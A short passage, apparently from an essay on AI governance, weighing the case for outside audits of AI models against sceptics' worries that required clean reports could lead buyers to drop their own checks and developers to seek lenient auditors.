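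Advocates reply that the alternative to outside audits is trusting developers to assess their own work. According to Brundage and colleagues, publishing more information cannot replace audits, because many of the relevant details are legitimately confidential and take an expert to interpret. The formula also omits flaws that developers fix because they expect an outside audit. Anthropic discovered its fourth incident while gathering records for METR, before METR had reported anything.

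The advocates have the better case now, because most developers would probably release their models with or without an outside audit, so even a weak audit can prevent some harm. The sceptics' case would become stronger if governments or large customers required a clean report before a model could be used. Cautious buyers might then drop their own checks, and developers would have a reason to look for the auditor most likely to miss problems.
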